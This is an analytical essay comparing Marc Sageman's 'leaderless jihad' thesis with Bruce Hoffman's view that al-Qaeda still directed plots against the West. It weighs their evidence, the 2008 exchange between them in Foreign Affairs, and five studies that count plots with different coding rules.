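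Sageman drew his data from trial transcripts, other legal documents and published interviews. According to *Leaderless Jihad*, a critical 2009 review in Middle East Quarterly, his 2004 book covered 172 people and his 2008 book more than 500. Most came from the middle class. Nearly two-thirds had attended university, the great majority were married, and very few showed any mental disorder. Only about a quarter had been deeply religious when young.

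These averages fit the earlier generations better than the one the book is mainly about. Sageman divides jihadists into three waves: the men who fought the Soviets in Afghanistan in the 1980s, those who went there to join al-Qaeda in the 1990s, and those who took up the cause after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In 2008 he described the third wave as mostly the poorly educated teenage children of unskilled immigrants, which does not match the profile of the whole sample. Readers could not work out how many of the 500 belonged to this wave because, as Hoffman pointed out in an exchange with Sageman, the new book did not list names and short biographies as the 2004 book had.

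### The "bunch of guys"

Sageman's best-known finding is that more than two-thirds of his sample, by his count, joined the movement through friendship or kinship. Some were friends from a local mosque who joined together, and others followed relatives who already belonged. He had expected al-Qaeda to recruit from the top and was surprised that it had no recruitment committee or recruiting budget. Instead he found what he called a "bunch of guys", friends who became extremists together.

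Sageman explains the change by what happens inside the group. Friends who share a grievance talk mostly to one another and confirm one another's beliefs. They dismiss contrary information as Western propaganda. Members who think the others have gone too far drop out, so the average view hardens even if none of the remaining members has changed his mind. Those who stay come to regard the group as a substitute family, which makes leaving harder.

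In *The Stagnation in Terrorism Research* (2014), Sageman added that more than a decade of searching in the United States had turned up no al-Qaeda recruiters except undercover FBI agents. That may be true of the United States, but David Tucker, a scholar at the Naval Postgraduate School, mentions an al-Qaeda recruiter who worked in person in Belgium and sent men to Pakistan.

The men who led the September 2001 attacks are one of Sageman's examples of radicalization among friends. Mohamed Atta and three other key plotters met as students in Hamburg, embraced militancy there, and then went to Afghanistan to look for al-Qaeda. But al-Qaeda directed their plot, so a group can form on its own and still end up under al-Qaeda's orders. The "bunch of guys" finding explains where volunteers come from, but Sageman needed a separate argument to show that newer volunteers could no longer find anyone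 to direct them.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a different problem in *Leaderless Jihad*, an October 2008 review in The New Republic. Sageman's database contains only terrorists, so even if most of them radicalized among friends, that does not show that friendship made them radical. Countless groups of angry friends never hurt anyone. Sunstein compares this to finding that most major-league baseball players had churchgoing parents and concluding that churchgoing parents produce baseball players. Sageman had made much the same complaint about biographies of individual terrorists, which cannot show how their subjects differ from people who never turned to violence.

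Sunstein thought it plausible that like-minded people push one another to extremes, because experiments support the idea. He and his colleagues had about 3,000 citizens consider a personal injury case, first alone and then in 500 juries of six. After deliberating, the juries usually awarded more than their median member had wanted, and many awarded at least as much as their most severe member had wanted. Psychologists call this tendency group polarization. But Sageman's data do not show how often it leads to violence, or what distinguishes the few groups that attack from the others.

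### The four parts of radicalization

In Senate testimony given while the book was in press, *Radicalization of Global Islamist Terrorists* (2007), Sageman described radicalization as having four "prongs". He told the senators that these were not stages and could come in any order, but the publisher's description of the book presents them as a four-step process.

Moral outrage is anger at what a person sees as a grave wrong, such as killings or rapes. Before 2003 the usual sources were the wars in Bosnia and Chechnya, the second Palestinian uprising and the conflict in Kashmir. After that, Sageman found, Iraq dominated every conversation he had with Muslims about the West. Local events, especially police actions against Muslims, could also provoke outrage, and people came to link events in their own neighborhood with wars far away.

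The belief that the West is waging a war against Islam then makes many separate wrongs seem like one. Sageman thought this idea was deliberately vague and that officials paid far too much attention to ideology. After following trials in several countries, he concluded that the defendants were not Islamic scholars or intellectuals of any kind. They imagined themselves as heroes, like the Muslim conquerors of the seventh century or the fighters who beat the Soviets, and he thought their feelings explained their actions better than their beliefs did.

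The interpretation must also match a person's own experience, and Sageman used this third part to explain why European police had arrested Muslims on terrorism charges at about five times the American rate, relative to the size of the Muslim population. The United States had admitted Muslim doctors, engineers and businessmen, whose families were on average better off than other Americans. Europe had brought in unskilled laborers after the Second World War, and their sons faced high unemployment and discrimination. When Sageman asked Muslims why they had failed at work, Americans usually said they had not tried hard enough, while Europeans would shrug and say, "I'm Muslim."

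Arrest figures also reflect police behavior, so they are a rough measure of militancy. Sunstein doubted that openness protects a country as well as Sageman thought. Britain had tried hard to be multicultural but still produced a good deal of terrorism, and the men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 had operated from New Jersey.

The fourth part is mobilization through networks. Many people are angry, interpret events this way and feel that their own lives confirm it, but almost none become terrorists. Sageman thought the few who did had friends who were also radicalizing, and that they decided on violence together. Most of the explanation therefore depends on this part, which Sunstein found the least supported by the data. Sageman never showed how the four parts combined in the lives of 50 or 100 of the people in his sample.

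### Why the new groups were on their own

In his reply to Hoffman, Sageman wrote that radicalization now took place in a "hostile, post-9/11, wired environment", which had produced scattered, disconnected groups. Before 2001 a group of friends in Hamburg or London could travel abroad, find a camp and return as members of al-Qaeda. In Sageman's view this made the movement look more unified than it was. After 2001 governments watched travelers and closed the large camps, and by 2007 he thought only some British militants, who had family in Pakistan, could still meet al-Qaeda's people in person. The rest hoped an attack would earn them acceptance as members.

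The same pressure made it risky to meet at home. Sageman argued that as the police began to watch mosques and other gathering places, young militants moved to online forums, which gave them the encouragement they had once found among friends. The change began around 2004 and brought in younger people and more women. The forums also linked groups that had never met. He told the senators that the "true leader" of the movement was the collective discussion on half a dozen influential forums, which organized terrorism worldwide like an "invisible hand". He meant that many separate decisions produced a pattern nobody had planned. Depending on so few websites still left the movement with a weak point.

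Sageman's typical example was the Hofstad network in the Netherlands, a group of young people who had mostly grown up there. Mohammed Bouyeri, who was linked to the network, murdered the filmmaker Theo van Gogh in Amsterdam in 2004, and others reportedly planned to attack politicians, the parliament and the airport. Sageman also cited a group from the suburbs of Toronto, whom Canadian authorities accused of plotting truck bombings.

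Sageman wrote in the book that "Al Qaeda Central is of course not dead, but it is still contained operationally". He thought its surviving leaders had the expertise to do harm and were surely plotting to use it, and he wanted governments to capture or eliminate them. They still put out inspiration and general guidance online, but they could not command the people who acted in their name. He called the new wave the main threat to the West, though not the only one. So of the four things that leaders supply, he thought al-Qaeda Central could still offer Western militants inspiration and strategy, but could give orders or training to very few of them.

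### Why he expected it to fade, and what he advised

Sageman also thought the movement would burn itself out because it was self-limiting in both capability and appeal. Groups without training planned badly, and the police usually arrested them before they could act. He also thought the third wave was less committed than its elders. Government Executive's *Analyst warns of third Islamic terrorist wave, enabled by Internet* (February 2008) covered a talk in which he described most third-wave members as bored, unemployed young people who dreamed of glory. He argued that al-Qaeda had also failed wherever it tried to govern, citing Algeria in the 1990s, Afghanistan in 2001 and the Iraqi province of Anbar.

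Sageman's prediction that the movement would fade by itself is the most speculative part of his case. Afghans may have been glad to be rid of the Taliban, but it took an American invasion to remove them, so that example is weak evidence that a movement will fade by itself. Boredom and dreams of glory are also not limited to one generation. Sageman was inconsistent, too, about the danger in the meantime. A few months after the talk he wrote that the new movement was "every bit as dangerous as the old one", partly because a few of so many would-be terrorists were bound to be clever and bold enough to succeed.

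Sageman's policies follow from the four parts. To reduce outrage, he wanted American troops out of Iraq as soon as possible and police forces that recruited young Muslims. To weaken the idea of a war on Islam, he wanted the government to treat terrorists as ordinary criminals and arrest them quietly, without press conferences, because public victories made terrorists heroes to their admirers. He wanted to fight discrimination in jobs and at airports so that the idea would match fewer people's lives. Against the networks, he proposed quiet prosecutions and encouraging young Muslims who rejected violence to join the forums and argue back. He had no faith in a government "war of ideas" because he did not think ideas had motivated these men. He wanted the military used only to deny terrorists a sanctuary.

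Sunstein agreed about the forums, because groups polarize less when their members disagree from the start, but he found little evidence for the rest. Sageman credited the decline of al-Qaeda Central largely to the killing or capture of its members and the closing of its camps, and armies had done much of this. The exception for sanctuaries covers some of this, but it is a large exception. If the groups in Europe were isolated because al-Qaeda had lost its bases, they would stay isolated only while governments kept it from getting new ones. Middle East Quarterly added that jihadists had suffered heavy losses in Iraq since early 2007, and Sageman had to weigh those losses against the recruits the war brought them.

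### Tucker's test of the internet claim

Sageman wrote that the internet "has dramatically transformed the structure and dynamic" of the threat by changing how terrorists interact. Tucker (2010), in *Jihad Dramatically Transformed*, checked Sageman's evidence for this, which was one psychology article and six terrorism cases.

Sageman cited the article for the claim that feelings formed online are stronger than those formed offline on almost every measure. The article actually reported that, in two experiments, people who first met online liked each other more than people who first met in person did. It also found that online groups work much as other groups do, and that people tend to take online friendships offline.

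The cases did not support Sageman's argument any better. In the Madrid bombing the internet was the source of an inspirational document, and in a Cairo bombing it was the source of bomb-making instructions. Terrorists, including the September 2001 hijackers, had used it for such support before 2004. In the other four cases, which included Hofstad and the Toronto group, the plotters communicated both online and face to face. Only the German plotters had first met online. In three of the six cases, the plotters had first met at a mosque or in a religious group, the kind of setting Sageman said had lost its importance. Tucker also looked at several cases that came to light after the book appeared, and again found that the plotters had rarely first met in chat rooms.

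His largest body of evidence came from records that American forces had captured in Iraq. The terrorism analyst Clint Watts studied 177 foreign fighters from the Middle East and North Africa who had said how they met the person who arranged their journey. Of these, 84 percent named a social contact, 6 percent a relative and 6 percent a religious connection. Only 3.4 percent mentioned the internet. Countries with more internet users also tended to send fewer fighters.

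These figures have limited bearing on Sageman's argument, because the men were travelling to join an insurgency, which requires someone who can get them across a border. Sageman was writing about young people in the West who stayed at home. Tucker acknowledged that the internet might matter more where militants have fewer people nearby to turn to, but he thought the Western cases supported the same conclusion. He also accepted that better evidence for Sageman might appear later. As Tucker said, the six cases are too few to settle much, but Sageman had based a sweeping claim on them.

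If Sageman is wrong about the forums, he loses his explanation of what holds the movement together. There would be no "invisible hand", only separate groups of friends who read the same propaganda. He would also lose his answer to the objection that resorting to leaderless terrorism is an admission of failure. He conceded that this used to be true, but thought the internet had changed it. Police would do better to keep watching the places where people meet than to shift their attention to chat rooms.

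The "bunch of guys" finding still holds, and Tucker's evidence strengthens it, since nearly all of the fighters in the captured records had joined through people they knew. A plot's autonomy also does not depend on where the plotters met, because friends from a mosque can plan an attack without help from abroad just as easily as friends from a forum.

Sageman had shown that personal ties could make recruiters unnecessary, but the same ties could also lead volunteers to al-Qaeda and its camps. Bryant Neal Vinas, an American convert reportedly drawn to Islam by al-Qaeda's online videos, went to Pakistan, where a friend put him in touch with the organization. The British militants with relatives in Pakistan, whom Sageman treated as an exception, also reached it through personal ties.

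### What he later changed

Sageman worked with the American intelligence agencies for eight years and became more critical of them. In his 2014 article he said that events since the book had borne out his prediction of small groups acting alone. But he granted that ideology was an important part of any explanation and that researchers still understood little about the internet's influence. His book had offered four parts of an answer to what leads people to turn to political violence, but he now conceded that nobody yet knew.

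Sageman then rebuilt his explanation around social identity, meaning the group a person identifies with, particularly in a crisis. The four parts of his earlier explanation already contained this idea, since a war on Islam matters most to people who feel under attack themselves. The newer model gives more weight to what governments do. According to the publisher's summary of the companion book, *Turning to Political Violence*, Sageman thinks the interaction between a state and its disaffected citizens leads some of them to disillusionment and outrage, and a few to murder.

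Sageman's *Misunderstanding Terrorism* (2016) also argues that the United States had badly overestimated the danger, partly for a statistical reason. Suppose that one person in a community of 100,000 is planning an attack, and that the police have a list of warning signs that always identifies a plotter but also wrongly flags one innocent person in a hundred. They would have to investigate about 1,000 innocent people along with the plotter. If the plot were directed from abroad, they might instead intercept a call to Pakistan. The fewer ties a group has to any organization, the more the police must rely on warning signs.

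For the new book, Sageman counted plots instead of people. He included every jihadist plot or attack that reached the European Union, North America, Australia or New Zealand between 11 September 2001 and 10 September 2011, whether it involved al-Qaeda or its allies or only local people acting in the movement's name. Plaw (2017), in *Senior Fellow Marc Sageman's Latest Book Reviewed on H-Net*, gives the total as 66 plots involving 220 people. Sageman found that the threat was not rising at the end of the decade, and that the great majority of the plots came from homegrown groups or individuals with "no significant connection" to a foreign terrorist organization. He took this to support his view that the threat was leaderless and that al-Qaeda was on the run.

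This is better evidence than the 2008 book offered, because it covers a whole population of plots and Sageman printed the list. It also covers more than three years after his prediction. But it gives small and large plots the same weight, and it ends before the Islamic State's attacks in Europe. The result also depends on what Sageman counted as a significant connection.

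## Hoffman's case that al-Qaeda still directed the threat

Bruce Hoffman thought Sageman had taken the links between Western plotters and Pakistan far too lightly. His review of *Leaderless Jihad*, "The Myth of Grass-Roots Terrorism", appeared in the May/June 2008 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that al-Qaeda Central had begun to collapse after September 2001 but had since regrouped in Pakistan's border region and was again plotting major attacks from there.

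Hoffman called local groups a critical part of the global terrorist network, and described al-Qaeda as a flexible organization that worked from the top down and the bottom up at once. On this view, friends who radicalize together in a British suburb are potential recruits. The Hamburg students also started as a group of friends, and how a group began is little evidence of who may be directing it a year later.

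Hoffman's position is easier to defend than Sageman's, because a few well-documented directed plots would show that al-Qaeda could still give orders, whereas Sageman had to show that such plots had become rare. But it is also less informative, because an organization that works both from the top down and from the bottom up could produce almost any mixture of plots. Hoffman's review never estimated what share of them al-Qaeda directed.

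### The American intelligence assessments

Most of Hoffman's evidence came from official sources. In July 2007 the American intelligence agencies published the main conclusions of a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *The Terrorist Threat to the US Homeland* (2007), drafters from across the agencies worked on it for months, two outside experts read it, and the heads of all 16 agencies approved it. The agencies concluded that al-Qaeda was and would remain the most serious terrorist threat to the United States. They judged that it had protected or rebuilt a safe haven in Pakistan's tribal areas, its operational lieutenants, and its top leadership.

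Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, repeated this to the Senate in February 2008. In his *Annual Threat Assessment of the Director of National Intelligence* (McConnell, 2008), he called the leadership in the border region al-Qaeda's "most dangerous component". He said the haven offered many of the advantages of the old Afghan bases, though it was smaller and less secure, and that new Western recruits had been arriving there since mid-2006. He also said al-Qaeda had lost many senior planners but had found effective replacements. Hoffman emphasized this last point. If al-Qaeda was replacing its dead and captured commanders, it was surviving as an organization and had no need to turn into a leaderless movement.

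The assessments contradict Sageman's ranking of threats, since they describe al-Qaeda Central, rather than local groups, as the most serious danger to the United States. But Hoffman quoted them selectively. The agencies also judged that worldwide counter-terrorism had constrained al-Qaeda's ability to strike the United States, which is close to Sageman's view that security measures hampered its leaders. They wrote of a growing number of "self-generating cells" in Western countries, and thought that small numbers of alienated people could find one another and prepare an attack without a central organization, training camp or leader. McConnell gave homegrown extremists a separate section, and his examples included a group of immigrants arrested for planning to attack Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey.

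Hoffman also read more into McConnell's testimony than the written statement supports. He wrote that al-Qaeda in Iraq had dispatched members to set up cells in other countries, and he took this as evidence against a bottom-up movement. McConnell said that fewer than 100 men had "moved" from Iraq, which leaves open whether anyone had sent them. Nor did McConnell claim that bin Laden and Zawahiri were running operations themselves. He said security concerns kept them from running al-Qaeda day to day, and that they passed inspiration and operational guidance to followers through public statements. Sageman accepted that the leaders still did something like this. Their lieutenants are better evidence for Hoffman, because McConnell thought they could direct operations around the world, but Hoffman needed cases in which they had done so.

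Officials also disagreed among themselves. In late January 2008, days before McConnell testified, the State Department's counter-terrorism coordinator, Dell Dailey, said that al-Qaeda's leaders had "much, much less central authority". The Washington Examiner's *Al Qaeda's Resurgence* (2008) says almost nobody would have questioned Dailey's view four years earlier, so opinion had been moving in Hoffman's direction. The agencies cautioned that their judgments could rest on fragmentary information and were not proof, and the published estimate gives no confidence level for its claims about al-Qaeda's recovery.

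### The British evidence

Hoffman could cite actual plots in Britain. Manningham-Buller (2006), the head of MI5, the domestic security service, said in a rare public speech that November, *The international terrorist threat to the UK*, that her officers knew of nearly thirty plots. These often had links to al-Qaeda in Pakistan, which used them to guide and train "largely British foot soldiers". She dated the first al-Qaeda-related plot against Britain to November 2000, before the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

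Manningham-Buller's statement that plots often had links to al-Qaeda is the best evidence in Hoffman's review, but "often" is imprecise, and a link might be an order, a training course or a single meeting. She also said that al-Qaeda directed some of the networks MI5 was watching and had only loosely inspired others. She listed friends and families among those who radicalized people, as Sageman would have. The growth in MI5's caseload is harder to interpret. She counted more than 1,600 people engaged in plotting or supporting terrorism, and a year later her successor, Jonathan Evans, counted about 2,000. Evans attributed the rise partly to MI5's own expansion and partly to a steady flow of new recruits, according to *Public Speaking*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI.

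Hoffman's most original claim was that al-Qaeda had cultivated this threat deliberately. He wrote that by 1999 the British authorities knew of its subversion campaign among British Muslims and believed that some 3,000 of them had returned home after training in camps in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Yemen and elsewhere. Al-Qaeda members had settled in Muslim neighborhoods, won support, and picked out recruits the police had never noticed. If so, the groups Sageman thought had formed by themselves were partly the result of a strategy al-Qaeda had adopted a decade earlier.

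Sageman's method could easily miss this kind of recruitment. If a plotter told a court that a friend brought him into the movement, Sageman would count him as having joined through friendship. But if the friend had trained in an al-Qaeda camp and come home with instructions to recruit others, al-Qaeda would have recruited the plotter through the friend, even though the plotter's answer was true.

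Hoffman did not show that this happened often. He named no source for the figure of 3,000, and the number of trainees does not show how many came home with instructions. Al-Suri had complained that many trainees went home from Afghanistan with no intention of fighting. Hoffman also implied that Manningham-Buller had described al-Qaeda members embedding themselves in British communities. In her published speech, she said that "radicalising elements within communities" were exploiting grievances and grooming the young, but not that al-Qaeda had placed them there.

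Sageman treated Britain as an exception because British militants with relatives in Pakistan could still reach al-Qaeda. If he was right, Hoffman's best evidence came from the one country where Sageman would expect to find it. But Britain was a major exception, since the 2006 airliner plotters were based there. McConnell also told the Senate that in the summer of 2007 the United States and its allies had broken up plots in Denmark and Germany linked to al-Qaeda and its associates, so Britain was not the only exception.

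### Hoffman's criticism of the scholarship

Hoffman also thought the book was poor scholarship, and he criticized some of the history Sageman had used to argue that violent movements could grow without direction. Sageman wrote that the Irish Republican Army began in a Boston pub and crossed to Ireland during the First World War. Hoffman traced it to underground associations that formed in Ireland in the eighteenth century and spread to the United States in the middle of the nineteenth. A series of organizations followed, including the Irish Republican Brotherhood and Clan na Gael.

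Sageman had also attributed the 1914 murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to anarchists acting without any central organization. Hoffman replied that the assassin, Gavrilo Princip, was not an anarchist. He belonged to Young Bosnia, a group opposed to Habsburg rule that had ties to the Black Hand, a secret Serbian organization aided and trained by Serbian army intelligence. On Hoffman's account, the murder looks like an affiliated plot, which makes it a bad example for Sageman. But this mistake does not change what the trial records show about plots in Madrid or Toronto.

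Hoffman's complaint about network research is closer to the main dispute. Sageman presented his work as a study of social networks, but according to Hoffman he cited none of the standard authors, such as Kathleen Carley and David Krackhardt on covert networks, or Ami Pedahzur and Arie Perliger on terrorist ones. When Sageman claimed that much of the literature had until recently been about definitions of terrorism, he cited a book from 1984. Hoffman agreed that much of the field was bad, and quoted the military historian Michael Howard, who had said thirty years earlier that the field attracted "phoneys and amateurs". But Hoffman did not explain what the missing studies had found or how they would have changed Sageman's conclusions. They might have helped test whether a few well-connected people linked cells that looked separate.

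Hoffman said that other claims in the book had no evidence behind them. One was that al-Qaeda had no sleeper cells in the United States. Since 2001 the agencies had found only a handful of people there with ties to its senior leaders, which favors Sageman but does not prove that there were no cells. Hoffman said there was also no evidence that the main Pakistani jihadist groups cared only about taking Kashmir from India. McConnell supports him on this, as he expected these groups to keep assisting attacks in Afghanistan and men they had trained to feature in al-Qaeda's plans abroad.

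### The exchange of July/August 2008

Sageman answered in the next issue of Foreign Affairs, which also printed a rejoinder by Hoffman. His main charge was that Hoffman had misrepresented his book. Hoffman had written that, according to the book, al-Qaeda had ceased to exist as an organizational or operational entity and local groups were the entire threat. Sageman quoted passages that described al-Qaeda Central as contained but not dead and urged governments to eliminate its core members or capture and try them. The texts support him on these points, since the book called for action against those members because they were still plotting.

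Hoffman replied that he was relieved to see Sageman "finally" recognize the danger, although the passages Sageman quoted came from the book Hoffman had reviewed. Hoffman's argument about emphasis was better. The book's first paragraph describes the threat as having evolved from "a structured group of al Qaeda masterminds" into "a multitude of informal local groups", and Hoffman reasonably expected to find the thesis there. His review had also quoted Sageman as calling al-Qaeda Central "neutralized operationally", which is stronger than "contained". Sageman did not disown that phrase in his letter, and a later account of the dispute, the Hudson Institute's *How al Qaeda Works*, treats it as his central claim.

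Other readers understood the book much as Hoffman did. New America's announcement of a talk by Sageman, *Jihad and 21st Century Terrorism*, described al-Qaeda as "no longer the central organizing force" behind attacks. Even Sageman's publisher, Penn Press, quoted the commentator Elkus, who summarized him as arguing that al-Qaeda's core operational capabilities "are no more". Sageman's book included the qualifications, but many readers evidently missed them or gave them little weight.

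Sageman misread Hoffman in turn, accusing him of claiming that self-organizing groups of friends were a "myth". Hoffman's review uses the word in its title but accepts that such groups exist and matter. Hoffman began his rejoinder by remarking that a book titled *Leaderless Jihad* would seem to explain itself. By that standard, the title of his review would commit him to the view that Sageman attributed to him.

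Hoffman and Sageman also disagreed about what should count as evidence. Sageman objected that Hoffman relied on secondary sources and political statements, meaning published summaries of intelligence, congressional testimony and the work of other experts. He preferred primary sources, above all court documents, because defendants can challenge the government's claims in court. He said that trial transcripts from eight countries showed homegrown groups forming on their own.

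Court records have an advantage here, but they arrive late. When Manningham-Buller spoke, 99 defendants in 34 British cases were awaiting trial, and she could not discuss those cases. Early accounts can mislead in either direction, and Sciolino and Schmitt (2008) reported examples of both in *A Not Very Private Feud Over Terrorism*, in the New York Times. The London bombings and an earlier plot to use fertilizer bombs in the London area both seemed homegrown until evidence appeared that some of the men had trained in Pakistan. In the Madrid case, several Spanish officials and experts claimed a link to al-Qaeda that later evidence undermined.

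Hoffman also found Sageman inconsistent. Sageman's book mocked scholars who trusted anonymous tips from intelligence agencies, yet his letter relied on what law enforcement agencies around the world had told him. Readers could check neither those conversations nor the intelligence behind the estimate.

Hoffman was right about the data. Sageman did not name his 500 cases, as he had in his 2004 book, so nobody could check whether the new evidence was better than anyone else's. In his letter, Sageman answered the complaint about method by pointing out that Hoffman's own book, *Inside Terrorism*, had no section on methodology, which may be embarrassing for Hoffman but does not help readers examine Sageman's cases.

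Sageman was right on a smaller point. Hoffman had described Sageman's approach as an analysis of individuals, but the "bunch of guys" theory is plainly about groups. Sageman also said that his book spent several pages weighing Hoffman's argument that al-Qaeda was on the march. If so, Hoffman was wrong to claim that Sageman had dismissed the official view as "alarmist" without explanation. But in his letter, Sageman did not defend what he had written about the IRA and Princip or mention the network researchers.

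### What they agreed on

Sageman wrote, with good reason, that his and Hoffman's practical recommendations were "not that far apart". Hoffman ended his review by calling on governments both to keep killing or capturing senior al-Qaeda leaders and to break the cycle of recruitment among Sageman's "bunches of guys". Hoffman said that military means alone could not defeat al-Qaeda. Sageman also wanted governments to remove the core leaders, but he devoted most of his policy advice to the local groups. Neumann, Evans and Pantucci (2011), in *Locating Al Qaeda's Center of Gravity*, observed that popular accounts had made the two positions more extreme and more mutually exclusive than either man intended.

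They still disagreed about which threat was larger and whether al-Qaeda Central was recovering or declining. Robert Gates, the defense secretary and a former head of the CIA, partly agreed with both sides. He told an audience in Singapore that al-Qaeda was training European and possibly American recruits, and that violent extremist networks were also developing.

### Money and policing

Sciolino and Schmitt reported that people from the White House to the CIA thought the debate important, and predicted that officials would use it in fights over which programs the next administration should favor. If the main danger came from local groups, much of the work would belong to local police and the FBI, and a new president might think he could spend less on a counter-terrorism effort that cost billions of dollars. If it came from al-Qaeda's leaders abroad, money would keep going to the CIA, the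 State Department, the military and the investigators of terrorist finance. Peter Bergen, who sided with Hoffman, said that if the jihad was leaderless he could find something else to do, because the threat was over. Steven Simon of the Council on Foreign Relations remarked that describing a program in terms of terrorism was one way to enlarge its budget.

These incentives do not show that either man was wrong. Sageman was then scholar-in-residence at the New York Police Department, a local force that would gain if officials accepted his view. But he also claimed supporters among agents and analysts at the CIA, which would lose. Hoffman said that many mainstream academics and the 2007 estimate were on his side.

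The choice was less stark for local police because both men believed in community outreach, as the National Institute of Justice noted. One study the institute cited found that Arab-American communities responded better to state and local agencies than to federal ones after September 2001, and that outreach had helped rebuild trust in those communities. Another, on how terrorist groups gather and pass on information, found evidence for both models of organization.

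The Institute sharpened the contrast by saying Hoffman believed that radicalization happens within a central elite that runs training camps abroad. But his review describes al-Qaeda finding and indoctrinating recruits inside British communities, so police who accepted it would also have had reason to pay attention to their own neighborhoods. The Institute's opening example fits neither view neatly. A group of young Somali-American men had disappeared from the Minneapolis area, and their relatives said they had gone to join a suspected terrorist organization in Somalia, from which they might return on American passports. Outreach at home might have stopped them from leaving, and shared intelligence might help the police notice if they came back.

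European investigators told Sciolino and Schmitt that they found the debate rather empty. France, Spain and Italy watched suspicious people at home and also tracked those who travelled. Baltasar Garzón, Spain's leading anti-terrorist magistrate, warned that choosing one view over the other could repeat an old mistake. In the 1990s, he said, investigators had seen only separate cells, "and then Al Qaeda came along". Garzón was criticizing the whole debate, but his example counts mainly against Sageman, because the mistake he described was overlooking the organization behind the cells.

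## How many plots al-Qaeda directed, and how the answer depends on coding

Neither Sageman nor Hoffman published a list of plots in 2008, so readers could not check how often al-Qaeda had directed them. Five studies published such lists between 2009 and 2012. They found that al-Qaeda or an allied group had a part in a quarter to more than half of recent jihadist plots against the West, depending on the study. The studies differed mainly in which plots they included and what they counted as al-Qaeda direction, and less in their accounts of what had happened.

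### The five counts

In *Confronting al-Qaeda*, his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Sageman (2009) explained which plots he counted. A plot had to aim at hurting people in North America, Australia or Western Europe. The plotters had to have started it themselves, done some of the planning in the West, and made some concrete preparation. They also needed at least a loose link, operational or inspirational, to al-Qaeda or one of its allies. He included failed and foiled plots but left out lone attackers who had no contact with anyone in the movement, even online. He counted 60 such plots between February 1993 and December 2008.

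Sageman then asked who had directed and controlled each plot. He attributed 12 (20 percent) to al-Qaeda itself, 15 (25 percent) to allied organizations and 32 (54 percent) to autonomous groups. The remaining plot, a 1996 bombing on the Paris Metro, is unsolved. Algeria's GIA was behind 11 of the 15 allied plots, all in France in 1994 and 1995, so the totals for the whole period are a poor guide to the threat in 2008. For the last five years, Sageman counted six al-Qaeda plots, two by its allies and 25 autonomous ones. He told the senators that 78 percent were autonomous, but 25 out of 33 is 76 percent.

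Paul Cruickshank's *The Militant Pipeline* (New America, 2011) surveys 32 plots between 2004 and 2011, including only those he judged "serious". He found that 53 percent had operational or training links to established jihadist groups in Pakistan, and 6 percent had links to Yemen. The Pakistani groups included al-Qaeda's allies, such as the Pakistani Taliban, who trained the man who tried to bomb Times Square in 2010.

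Mitchell Silber, director of intelligence analysis at the New York Police Department, was even more selective, examining 16 of the most important plots since 1993 in a 2011 article for the Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at the US military academy at West Point. In most of them, Western men had radicalized at home and gone abroad on their own initiative, usually to train or fight in Afghanistan. In nine of the 16 plots, Silber describes al-Qaeda then redirecting such men to attack the West. He found only one case, in Lackawanna, New York, in which an al-Qaeda member came to a Western town and delivered recruits to the organization.

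Crone and Harrow identified 80 Islamist plots in the West from 1989 to 2008 that injured people or were meant to, and found details of the participants in 68. They coded a whole plot as affiliated if at least one person in the group had travelled to a conflict zone, trained abroad, fought abroad or belonged to an international organization. They did not ask directly who controlled the plot.

Jordán (2012) used the broadest inclusion criteria. In *Analysis of Jihadi Terrorism Incidents in Western Europe, 2001–2010*, he tried to include every incident the media had reported, and counted 85. He treated a group as linked if police or judicial sources quoted in the press tied it in some way to a larger organization. He classed 41 incidents as linked. Of the other 44, 29 involved independent cells and 15 involved people acting alone.

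| Study | Plots | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sageman | 33 in the West, 2004–2008 | An organization directed the plot | 24% |
| Crone and Harrow | Plots in the West, 2004–2008 | At least one member trained abroad | 37% |
| Jordán | 85 incidents in Western Europe, 2001–2010 | Any reported tie to an organization | 48% |
| New America | 32 "serious" plots, 2004–2011 | Direction by, or training with, a group in Pakistan | 53% |
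| Silber | 16 major plots, 1993–2009 | Al-Qaeda sent volunteers to attack the West | 56% |

### Which plots go on the list

Sageman and Cruickshank found almost the same number of plots with foreign backing. *Recent Trends in Global neo-Jihadi Terrorism in the West*, a draft paper in which Sageman updated his survey for the tenth anniversary of the September 2001 attacks, lists 63 plots over the decade: 15 by al-Qaeda, eight by its allies, and 40 by people whom al-Qaeda had only inspired. Going by his descriptions, 15 of the plots since 2004 led back to al-Qaeda or an allied group in Pakistan, and two led to Yemen. Cruickshank's percentages work out at 17 linked to Pakistan and two to Yemen. The two lists may not match case by case, but the totals are close enough to show that the dispute is mainly about plots with no foreign backing. Sageman counted any that had got as far as a step like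 buying materials, and Cruickshank dropped many of them as not serious.

Leaving out less serious plots makes sense, because counting a plan to destroy several airliners the same as an attempted stabbing ignores how many people each might have killed. But judgments of seriousness can be circular. If an analyst takes a plot more seriously because one of its members trained in Pakistan, serious plots will tend to have Pakistani links by definition. Silber's sample has the same limit because he chose his 16 plots for their importance. They are good evidence of how Westerners came to work for al-Qaeda but poor evidence of how often they did.

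Sageman's own exclusions also affect the count. He left out police stings because nobody can tell whether the suspects would have gone ahead without an undercover officer. Few of those suspects are likely to have had real ties to a foreign group, so including the stings would probably have raised the autonomous share. In 2009 he also left out unconnected lone attackers, many of whom he thought were acting on delusions. His later paper included people acting alone, who accounted for 11 of the 16 autonomous plots in the last four years it covered. He took this as strong support for leaderless jihad, but part of the increase in autonomous plots since his 2009 survey could come from the decision to include people acting alone.

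Jordán's near-even split depends on what he counted as one incident. He listed actions by the same cell on different days separately, so the Dutch Hofstad network appears seven times and an Italian convert who acted alone appears four times. The Madrid bombers and the cell behind the 2007 London car bombs and Glasgow airport attack appear twice each. If each of these counted once, 40 of 74 cases, or 54 percent, would be linked, and linked cases would become the majority.

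Counting people instead of plots lowers the share again. Bromund and Roach (2009), in *Islamist Terrorist Plots in Great Britain*, found that at least 27 of 87 people convicted (31 percent) had trained or sought training in Pakistan or Afghanistan. In Sageman's draft, only 21 of about 210 plotters in the West over the decade had come back from an al-Qaeda camp. That is a tenth of the plotters, but al-Qaeda's plots were nearly a quarter of the total, because a trained man usually went home and recruited his friends. Police would need the share of plotters to estimate how many suspects had foreign ties, and the share of plots to estimate how many plots they could detect by watching travellers.

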